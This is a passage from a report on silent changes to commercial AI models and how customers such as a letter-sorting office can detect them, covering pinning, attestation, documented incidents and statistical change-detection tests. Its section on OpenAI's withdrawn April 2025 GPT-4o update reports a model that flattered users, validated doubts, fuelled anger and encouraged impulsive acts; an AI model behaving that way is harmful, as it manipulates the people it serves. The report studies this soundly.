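| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

So even a dated snapshot returned dozens of different values. This makes the field useless as a simple alarm. If $p_k$ is the share of responses with value $k$, two responses picked at random have the same value with probability

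$$\sum_k p_k^2\;\le\;\max_k p_k$$

For the model name with the most consistent responses, two randomly chosen responses would match at most 18.8% of the time, so an office that compared them would see a "change" at least 81% of the time.

The study shows that a customer can't use the fingerprint field to confirm that a configuration is the same, but it doesn't show that the models changed how they answer. Ristea and Mavroudis report the fingerprints without comparing the answers that came with them, and OpenAI has not published exactly what the values represent. A new value may mean different hardware or a software update that changes no labels. A popular model may also run on many groups of servers, each with its own value. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, which a count of fingerprints can't establish.

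The fingerprints seem to carry some information about the version. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two snapshots. This fits OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed at the time. If OpenAI had moved the alias to the November snapshot, a customer with a list of past values might have noticed. But OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer interface doesn't include it.

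### Pinning and its limits

Pinning means specifying a snapshot in every request, as Mahmoudi and colleagues recommend, and recording which one was used. It prevents the provider from changing the weights behind an alias without the office's knowledge. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within four days without changing the model's name. Pinning takes almost no effort, and an office that uses a model to decide how long people wait has little excuse not to do it.

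Pinning a model version works only as long as the provider keeps serving the same model under that name, and the recent changes at Google show that a specific version number may not be enough. Pinning also does not stop the other layers of the service from changing. Anthropic tells customers who see unexpected differences under an unchanged name that the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

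The office also has to change models eventually, and pinning means that it does so all at once. A customer who pinned GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, has to leave it by January 2027, and OpenAI recommends a model from the GPT-6 generation instead. Such a jump may move many letters in a single day. But it doesn't move more letters in total than a series of small updates from the same old version $f_0$ to the same new one $f_n$. If the first and last versions disagree about a letter, at least one of the updates between them must have changed its label, so churn satisfies

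$$C(f_0,f_n)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(f_{k-1},f_k)$$

An office that follows every update may also reclassify letters that a later update moves back. In the heart-patient study by Shi and colleagues, the middle of the three GPT-4 versions raised the most false alarms. A hospital that switched directly from the first version to the last would have avoided them. But offices that stay on one version keep its errors for longer and get improvements later.

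The main benefit of a forced change is that the office knows the date in advance. Until then, it can run the same letters through both versions and see which ones change category. Sixty days may be tight, because in the earlier high-churn example the office needed about two months' worth of disputed letters to have a good chance of proving that a new version was better. It would therefore have to start with letters it had already saved.

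The office may also have to give up some of its settings. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default, and its latest interface has removed the setting. Google deprecated the same setting in July 2026. An office that had set the temperature to zero to keep its labels steady would lose that option when it changed models. It would then need to measure how much the new version's labels vary between identical runs before it could tell how many of the changed labels were due to a difference between the models rather than random variation.

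### Cryptographic proof of the configuration

A provider could also prove which configuration produced an answer by using cryptographic attestation, a method Ristea and Mavroudis describe. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the operator can't tamper with unnoticed. When the system starts, it commits to specific weights and settings. The hardware then issues a report that ties this configuration to a digital key, and the system signs each answer with the key. The office can check the signature without seeing the weights. If the provider changes anything covered by the report, the report changes too.

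The office must still trust the provider to set up attestation honestly, because a provider that controls the whole process could cheat. Attestation also needs special hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, doesn't yet exist for commercial AI services. Customers can't introduce it themselves. They can test a model's behaviour through its endpoint without the provider's help, but these tests can only indicate how likely it is that the model has changed.

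Attestation would also have much the same problem as the fingerprints. A report covering every layer might change with each software patch, though most of those patches probably wouldn't change any letter's category. A report covering only the weights would change much less often, but it would miss a new safety filter. Even a perfect system would show only that the configuration had changed, and the office would still have to run its own letters through the model to find out whether their categories had changed.

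### Running the model locally

An institution can avoid much of this by downloading a model whose weights are public and running it on its own computers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that a known version of such a model is fixed by definition. Nobody outside the institution can retire its copy or add a filter. The office can keep the old version for years, so it could rerun last year's letter if the writer complains.

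The office then has to pay for the computers and for people to look after them. It also has to choose among models with public weights, which may not include the one that sorts its letters best. Fixed weights also do not guarantee fixed labels. Michaelov and colleagues warn that differences in hardware and software can still affect the results. They advise researchers to record the hardware and software they use, note when and where they downloaded the model, and store a copy if they can, since its maker could update or withdraw the public version. An office should do the same and control who can replace the copy it uses.

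The office would lose most of these advantages if it rented an open-weight model from a hosting company. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a host may serve a compressed or otherwise modified version under the original name, and a customer can't easily tell. In Singh's comparisons, even recent compressed models typically differed from the originals on about 5% of questions. If the office tests the downloaded model and then pays a host to run it, the test results may not apply to the model that sorts its letters.

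## Documented changes in deployed models and their evidence

The best evidence that a deployed model has changed its labels comes from researchers who sent it the same cases on two dates and compared the answers. A provider's own account of an update or a fault confirms that something changed, but it seldom includes the number of labels affected. Users' complaints are weaker evidence, though some have led providers to find real faults.

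### Speech, sentiment and emotion services

In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested commercial services that recognise spoken words, judge whether a review is positive or read the emotion on a face. They ran each of twelve public datasets through three services in spring 2020 and again a year later. Accuracy changed by more than 1% in 12 of the 36 pairings of dataset and service. Most of these changes were between 1% and 3%, but Google's accuracy on one small collection of spoken digits changed by more than 20%. The data were the same both times, so the services must have changed.

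The same update could help one customer and hurt another. Amazon's sentiment service became more accurate on three collections of reviews and less accurate on a fourth. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell 7% on a large collection of spoken digits, partly because it misrecognized "four" as "five" more often, but rose 4% on a smaller collection over the same year. A bank whose customers read out their account numbers could not have predicted from either figure how the update would affect its own calls.

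To see errors like IBM's, Chen and colleagues compare confusion matrices, which are tables of true categories against assigned ones. If $y$ is the true category and $\hat y$ the assigned one, the change in each cell is

$$\Delta C_{ij}=P_{\text{new}}(y=i,\hat y=j)-P_{\text{old}}(y=i,\hat y=j)$$

They give the example of a sentiment service whose accuracy rises by two points. As percentages of all texts, the changes are:

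| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive texts | −1 | +1 |
| Negative texts | −3 | +3 |

The diagonal entries of the matrix add up to the two-point gain in accuracy. The columns show that the share of texts the service labels positive fell by four points. A shop that uses the service to track customer satisfaction would see a sudden drop and might blame its products. Because each request costs money, the paper also proposes MASA, a sampling method that estimates the matrix from fewer requests.

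Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, extended the measurements to 2022 and added tasks such as tagging photographs and reading text in street scenes. They published about 1.76 million predictions, so anyone can check which ones changed. Three results show how little accuracy reveals about churn:

| Service and dataset | Labels that changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2,000 spoken digits | 20.6% | +4 points |
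| Amazon, 25,000 film reviews | about 10% | about 1 point |
| Microsoft, 15,339 photographs of faces | about 3% | almost none |

The IBM row compares 2020 with 2021, and the other two rows average the changes between the three years of testing. The film reviews have only two categories, so a churn of 10% with a one-point change in accuracy means that roughly 5% of reviews (more than a thousand) went from right to wrong and a similar share went from wrong to right. Classifiers of this kind usually give the same answer to the same input, so run-to-run noise probably explains little of the churn.

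An update can change how a case is treated even when its label stays the same. Between 2020 and 2021, the confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by about 32 percentage points on the spoken digits whose labels hadn't changed, while its accuracy on the collection fell by 1.5 points. If a call centre passed calls to a person whenever the service's confidence was below 90%, fewer callers would reach a person after that update, despite the service's slightly lower accuracy.

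The digits also came from speakers with American, French and German accents. Google's service became more accurate overall, but the gap between the accents it handled best and worst widened.

These were small, specialised models, so their rates of change are weak evidence about a language model that sorts letters by a written instruction. But they do show that large providers changed the labels their commercial services assigned, sometimes for the worse.

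### The Perspective service and toxic text

Perspective is a Google service that websites use to moderate comments. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which is, roughly, rudeness that would make people leave a discussion. Researchers also use it to measure how often language models produce offensive text. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) checked whether Perspective's scores had stayed the same.

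Researchers had scored the roughly 100,000 sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts for toxicity by September 2020, and a different group scored them again in February 2023. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the number classed as toxic fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 openings moved out of the toxic category, and only 232 moved in.

Churn was therefore a little over 10%, nearly all of it in one direction. This looks like an almost pure boundary shift, but the choice of texts probably exaggerates it. The collection drew equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale, although few sentences on the web score near the top. Its high-scoring group would have included many sentences that the 2020 version overrated, and almost any later version would score those lower.

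Scores also fell for text that nobody had chosen by its score, so selection can't explain everything. HELM, a public comparison of language models, scored each model's output when the model joined and then kept that score. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of its 37 models. The share of toxic output changed for 13 of them, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic share dropped from 10.7% to 9.0%. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B fell two places, although its score hadn't changed.

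The updates to Perspective also affected research on making models less toxic. One technique, UDDIA, was published alongside scores for rival techniques that its developers had taken from an older paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs together, UDDIA's main toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Most of its rivals' scores fell too, and UDDIA compared less well with them than it had in the published results, where part of its advantage had come from the changes to Perspective.

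Perspective's operators announce updates on a mailing list, but they warn that they cannot announce every one and that scores may change without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the fall in UDDIA's score. They didn't study moderation, but a website that hid every comment scoring above 0.5 would presumably have hidden fewer of the same comments in 2023 than in 2020, even with the same rule. Some of the comments it stopped hiding may never have deserved to be hidden.

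### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of a changing language model, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), is easy to misread. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first version of the paper tested the models by asking whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June.

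Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes. They tried the models on 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had called almost every number prime in March and almost every number composite in June, while GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. In their view, the March and June versions of both models were equally bad at the task, and only the answer they tended to give had changed.

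Let $t$ be the share of primes that a model calls prime, and $f$ the share of composites that it calls prime. A test made only of primes measures $t$. A test with equal numbers of both measures

$$\frac{t+(1-f)}{2}=\frac12+\frac{t-f}{2}$$

A model that can't tell primes from composites has $t=f$, so it scores 50% on the mixed test no matter how often it answers "prime". On the test of primes alone, it can score anything from 0% to 100%.

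Chen and colleagues later added 500 random composites between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. That seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, since a model that called nearly every number prime would have scored about 50% in March too.

The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. Chen and colleagues left such numbers in, and about two-thirds of the composites in their range are even or end in 5. Three crude rules would score as follows:

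| Rule | Primes | Random composites | Mixed test | Composites without small factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always answer "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Answer "composite" if the number is even or ends in 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | about 67% | about 84% | 0% |

The last rule matches GPT-4's March score of 84% almost exactly, so a model could reach that score on this test with very little arithmetic. On Narayanan and Kapoor's numbers, the rule would look like a habit of always answering "prime". This doesn't prove that GPT-4 followed such a rule. In the paper's examples, GPT-4 wrote out longer reasoning, and when Chen and colleagues checked eight of its answers by hand, they judged the logic mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the model listed the possible factors without dividing by them.

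By June, GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it no longer made even the easy distinctions. Much of the change seems to come from how it answered. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but its answers fell from an average of 638 characters in March to four in June, enough only for a yes or no. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the March snapshot scored only 59.6%. Losing the written steps could therefore account for about 24 points of the 33-point drop.

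Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour. A developer builds most of the capability in a long, expensive first stage of training, then adjusts behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning, which can bring out an ability or suppress it. A new prompt might have recovered the June snapshot's written steps. But they concede that this is little comfort to someone whose product has stopped working. The letter office is in the same position, because it acts on the model's labels and does not benefit from an ability that its prompt no longer brings out.

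An office can easily repeat the mistake in the first version of the paper by testing an update only on letters that staff know to be urgent. A version that marks every letter urgent will then score 100%, and one that has become sensibly stricter may look broken.

The two snapshots were available at the same time under separate names, so the study measures how much changed in a version update. It does not show that OpenAI updated a model secretly. Part of the study can no longer be checked because, as Michaelov and colleagues note, both GPT-3.5 snapshots are out of service.

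### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is among the best-documented changes that a provider has admitted. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

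OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

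OpenAI's account includes no count of changed classifications. That weekend, the model might well have been more likely to agree with a caseworker who asked, "this one can wait, can't it?" A bare instruction to answer "urgent" or "routine" gives a flattering model much less to agree with, so the update could have had almost no effect on an automated sorting system. The episode does show that a provider can test an update and release it to the public without catching a change in behaviour that users notice within days.

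### Anthropic's serving faults

In August and September 2025, some of Anthropic's models gave worse answers because of faults in the systems that ran them. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) lists the company's paid API among the affected services, so the faults could reach customers who had built their own software on a pinned model.

InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's later technical account, which describes three overlapping faults:

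| Fault | Models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| An error in routing requests, related to the length of text a model can handle | Sonnet 4 | 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| A wrong setting on some servers, which corrupted the output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for the Opus models, until 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler bug in the step that finds the most probable next tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

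The compiler bug is the easiest to connect to sorting. If a model gives "urgent" a probability of 80% and the software fails to find the most probable token, the office may receive "routine" instead. The routing error could have caused two identical letters sent within the same minute to be handled differently. If an office had sent 500 letters to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, the error would have affected about 80 of them on average. Anthropic's figures count affected requests, many of which may still have returned the right label.

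The incident report also shows how long a provider can take to diagnose a fault. The earliest fault began on 5 August, but Anthropic didn't open a public incident until early September. It described two faults on 9 September, added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, and published a full account of three faults on 17 September. Each fault had produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

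### What users' complaints can show

Users noticed those faults before Anthropic explained them, and the company thanked them for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's statement that it never reduces model quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Many users suspect it of doing so when a model seems to get worse.

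On 14 April 2026, Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* reported complaints that Claude's performance had declined. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in Claude Code (its programming tool) and two related products.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction limiting the length of answers. By 20 April, it had reversed or fixed all three changes.

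Complaints about the first change began in early March, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish them from normal feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problem. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of testing. One test showed a 3% drop only when engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time.

Those who complained that the tool had become worse were right, and any who suspected a deliberate decision were only partly right. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, but when it lowered the default, it knowingly accepted slightly less intelligent answers in return for speed. A message inside the product explained this to users, so that change wasn't silent, though anyone who dismissed the message may have experienced it as if it were. Customers who sent requests through the programming interface were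 unaffected.

User complaints have been much weaker evidence of model changes. In the months before the prime-number study, many users were convinced that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which OpenAI denied. Narayanan and Kapoor report a popular alternative explanation, that people notice more of a model's limits as they use it more. They also suggest that fine-tuning had broken prompts that used to work. The complaints fit all three explanations, and the prime-number study could not show which was correct.

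A complaint is therefore a good reason to run a test, but a lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially for sorting. Programmers read the code that Claude writes and soon see when it fails, whereas the letter office's staff have no similar way to notice letters wrongly sorted into the routine pile.

### Fraud scores and fixed thresholds

Fraud detection comes closer to decisions about people. *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* (Dadok, 2018) describes the problem from the perspective of Sift, a company that scores online transactions for thousands of businesses. Sift scores each event from 0 (trustworthy) to 100 (high risk). A business chooses a threshold, such as 95, and blocks everything above it or sends it to a person for review.

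Sift retrains its models often because fraud changes. Each new model is better at ranking risky events above safe ones, but its scores may shift relative to a business's fixed threshold, as the essay marks did relative to a fixed pass mark. If the business then blocks more events, some of the extra blocks will stop fraud that the old model missed, and others will stop honest customers.

Sift measures the disruption as a relative change. If $p$ is the share of events that score above the business's threshold, then

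$$\theta=\frac{p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

In Dadok's example, a one-percentage-point rise from 20% to 21% of traffic gives reviewers 5% more work, while the same rise from 0.5% to 1.5% triples it. For a business with 100,000 transactions a day, the second rise would mean 1,500 reviews instead of 500.

Before it finishes launching a new model, Sift runs the old and new models on separate samples of each customer's traffic and looks for thresholds at which their results differ by more than chance would explain. It can then rescale the new scores to fit the old thresholds, or warn the customer and recommend a new threshold.

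This check detects changes in the volume of blocked traffic, but it misses updates that switch equal numbers of decisions from allow to block and from block to allow, because $\theta$ stays at zero. The two models score different events, so the comparison can't show which customers would have received a different decision. Dadok's account is good evidence that a provider considered the risk serious enough to build a system against it, but it doesn't report that any business blocked an honest customer because of an update.

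### From a changed label to a changed decision

None of these researchers or companies traced a changed label to a decision about a person. The measured cases involve film reviews, recorded digits, photographs and text from the web. OpenAI and Anthropic describe worse answers but don't say what anyone did with them. The Perspective study comes closest to showing a changed decision, but its cases were language models, and the change was in their ranking.

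Updates probably reclassify institutions' cases too often for rarity to be the explanation. Even the steadiest of the three services in the HAPI table changed about 3% of its labels, which would be 300 letters a month at the letter office's volume. Institutions with easier cases would see fewer changes, but many institutions use these services, and it would be surprising if none of their cases had been reclassified.

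It is plausible that many changed labels do no lasting harm. A fraud analyst may clear a customer whom the new model flagged, or a caseworker may still read an unflagged message the same afternoon. If a person reviews each case and is willing to overrule the model, the label may affect only the order of work. This reasoning applies much less to a business that blocks transactions automatically.

The records that would reveal a harmful change are also hard to assemble. They would have to include the original case, the label from each version and the decision that followed. The provider knows when it changed the model but usually doesn't know what institutions decided. The institutions may not know about the update, and they can't get the old version's label once that version is gone. The person whose letter was delayed knows only about the delay. Outside researchers rarely have access to the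 provider's or the institutions' records, which is probably why they test models on film reviews.

An institution that discovers such a change has reasons to keep quiet. Publishing it could invite complaints and claims from everyone whose case was reclassified, and the institution would have to explain why it hadn't checked. Providers publish accounts of faults partly because thousands of users are already complaining, but a few hundred people who don't know that their letters were sorted differently can't apply the same pressure.

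Given these obstacles, the public record would look much the same whether harmful reclassification was common or rare, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence either way. The letter office is better placed than any outside researcher to find out. If it had kept last spring's letters, their labels and a note of what staff did with each, it could run the letters through the current version of the model and look up what happened to the people whose letters would now go to a different pile.

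## Detecting that the model behind an endpoint has changed

The letter office can't rerun its saved letters every hour to see whether the provider has changed the model, but it can check the endpoint cheaply. OpenAI's fingerprints varied too much to be useful for this, so researchers have developed tests that send an endpoint the same short requests on different dates and compare the answers. The requests don't have to relate to the office's letters, nobody has to label anything, and the provider doesn't have to cooperate.

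### False alarms and missed changes

The office wants to know whether the model answering today is the one that answered before. Because the same request can get different answers, it has to compare distributions of answers. If $P$ is the distribution on the earlier date and $Q$ is today's, the test decides between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: P=Q\qquad\qquad H_1: P\neq Q$$

A false alarm occurs when the model is the same but the two samples differ by chance. A missed change occurs when the model has changed but the samples look alike. The test's power is its chance of catching a real change. If the office requires a bigger difference before it raises an alarm, it gets fewer false alarms but misses more changes.

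At the usual false-alarm rate of 5%, a test that runs every hour would raise about 438 false alarms a year. In the monitoring studies described below, a typical endpoint seemed to change only once or twice a year, so almost every alarm would be false. An office that tests every hour needs either to use a much stricter threshold or to wait until a difference has lasted several days before raising an alarm.

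### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Even at temperature zero, some noise remains. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, it arises because computers round to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds this back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives the same result. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

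A server processes requests from many customers in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The token scores for a letter therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. An identical batch would produce identical results, but a customer can't control what other customers send. The differences are tiny and matter mainly when two tokens have almost the same score.

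### Comparing samples of text

The most widely applicable method needs only the text that an endpoint returns. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had models continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, about ten times each. They measured the similarity $k$ of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. The distance between the old and new samples is

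$$D=E[k(\text{old},\text{old}')]+E[k(\text{new},\text{new}')]-2E[k(\text{old},\text{new})]$$

If the model hasn't changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the distance is about zero. For a one-word answer, "urgent" or "routine", the distance is $2(q_{\text{old}}-q_{\text{new}})^2$, where $q$ is the probability of "urgent". The squared gap $(q_{\text{old}}-q_{\text{new}})^2$ is the term that separated real change from noise in the formula for churn.

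To check whether a distance could be due to chance, the office can pool the old and new answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test raises an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is about 5%.

In simulations at that rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models (watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text). It detected almost every swap of one model for another, but its power was only about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

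Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The audit didn't follow the endpoints over time, but an office can use the same test to do so, with answers it saved earlier from an endpoint as the reference.

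#### Honest settings and partial changes

An endpoint's outputs can differ from those of the published weights even when the provider hasn't swapped the model, because honest providers choose default temperatures, repetition penalties and standing instructions, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) recalibrated an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test so that such settings would rarely trigger it. With 200 requests, the recalibrated test never detected a provider that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model.

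*API-TAIL* also proposes an alternative in which the auditor runs the advertised model locally, scores how improbable each of the endpoint's answers is under that model, and counts the outliers. A provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for that shift before counting. In the four main settings, it detected a 10% substitution between 33% and 100% of the time. It missed one substitute completely in another setting, and it can't check a model whose weights are private.

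Comparing an endpoint with its own past avoids part of this problem, since the provider's usual settings affect both samples. But if the provider tries an update on a tenth of its traffic, a small sample of text may well look unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the samples it evaluates.

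### Tracking token probabilities

Some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, and these contain much more information than the text alone. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "urgent" for a letter from 90% to 89%. An office that sees only the one-word answers would need nearly 15,000 answers for that letter from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing the change. If the endpoint returns the probabilities, a few requests may be enough.

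Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. The endpoint returns the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These fluctuate a little from request to request because of the rounding, so the method averages them over several requests. If $\bar a_i$ is the average for token $i$ and there are $n$ tokens, the test statistic is

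$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\,\text{old}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{new}}\right|$$

As before, shuffling the old and new requests shows how large $S$ would be by chance. One arbitrary letter can be enough because fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, so training on one subject also affects answers on others. In experiments on small open models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning (one adjustment of the weights after one training example). It was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes.

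The team also queried 189 endpoints every hour, for more than four months in all. To keep false alarms rare, they reported a change only if $S$ was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, and none occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

Nobody outside the providers can say how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

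### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return probabilities. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts on which two possible first tokens are nearly tied, which they call border inputs. Their method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), works as follows:

1. Send many one-token prompts to the endpoint, three times each, at the lowest temperature it allows. Keep those that produce more than one answer.
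2. Send each of these prompts 50 times and record the set of answers.
3. Later, send the same prompts again a few times.
4. Raise an alarm if the set of answers differs.

Three tries reveal a two-way tie 75% of the time. Border inputs are common, so finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the endpoints tested.

#### Why ties are so sensitive

Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score. If only tokens $a$ and $b$ are in contention, with scores $z_a$ and $z_b$, then at temperature $T$

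$$P(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_a-z_b)/T}}$$

Suppose the temperature is 0.01 and the scores are tied, so each token appears half the time. A tiny change in the weights that raises $z_a$ by 0.05 raises the probability of $a$ from 50% to 99.3%. On a prompt where $a$ leads by 2, the same change makes no visible difference, because $a$ already appears every time.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure how easily a test can detect a small change by a signal-to-noise ratio, which for two tokens is

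$$\text{SNR}^2=\frac{P(a)\,[1-P(a)]\,d^2}{T^2}$$

where $d$ is how strongly the change shifts the gap between the scores. For a tie, $P(a)[1-P(a)]$ stays at one quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, $P(a)[1-P(a)]$ shrinks faster than $T^2$, and the ratio falls to zero.

Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding can give two tokens the same score, and fluctuations from batching can then lead the model to choose either one. This noise complicates other tests, but it helps to reveal border inputs. If a provider eliminated the noise, some ties might always produce the same token, and B3IT would probably find fewer border inputs at temperature zero.

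Replacing the model should break most ties, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model. When two providers serve the same model, a border input at one provider has about 2.4 times the usual odds of being a border input at the other.

#### From a strict rule to a practical threshold

The strict rule in step 4 often raises false alarms when there are very few answers per prompt. If an unchanged model gives two answers equally often, there is a 25% chance that three requests all return the same one. With five such prompts, at least one would trigger a false alarm about 76% of the time. Ten requests per prompt would cut this to about 1%, but each check would cost more than three times as much.

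In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues used only five prompts, with three requests each, and measured the total variation distance between the new and old token frequencies. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies. For a two-way tie, the distance averages 0.25 when nothing has changed, because three answers can't split evenly. It rises to 0.5 if the model settles on one of the two tokens and to 1 if it switches to a new token.

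#### Detection quality and cost

Both Chauvin studies report detection quality as the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The costs assume a test every hour for a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

| Method | What it uses | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
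| Gao and colleagues' test, as in their paper | 50-token answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| The same test at temperature zero, with other settings | Short answers | 0.88 | $67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | One-token answers | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The first and third rows come from the 2025 study and the other two from the 2026 study. The 2026 study used more models and a wider range of changes, so small differences between the two pairs of rows mean little. Gao and colleagues' test at temperature zero costs $2.20 a year but reached only 0.61, so for an office that can't get probabilities, B3IT costs about a thirtieth as much as the cheapest alternative that comes close to its accuracy.

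The models in these experiments were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and many of the changes were deliberately tiny. Replacing one model with another changes far more than a single step of fine-tuning does. But an AUC of 0.9 isn't high enough to trust one hourly result, since an unchanged model outscores a changed one in a tenth of comparisons. Repeated checks make the result more reliable.

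### Eight lasting changes in 23 days

Chauvin and colleagues also ran B3IT on 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this condition, which is equivalent to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, though the endpoints were different and 23 days is a short period. At the average price of these endpoints, even hourly checks would cost only about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

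Chauvin and colleagues could match one of the eight to a provider's public notice. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which rents out access to open models, announced in its *Changelog* (2026) that it now sent requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company described this as a same-lineage upgrade "with compatible behavior". Chauvin and colleagues call the replacement an entirely different model and, judging by the names, it has twice as many parameters.

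Together AI's *Deprecations* says the company redirects requests to a new model after three days' notice if the model belongs to the same lineage and its behaviour is "strongly compatible". If prompting or style changes materially, the company gives two weeks' notice and customers must switch themselves, because it considers a silent redirect misleading. The company decides which rule applies. Yet it advises customers who are changing models to run a comparison first, since "replacement models rarely behave identically".

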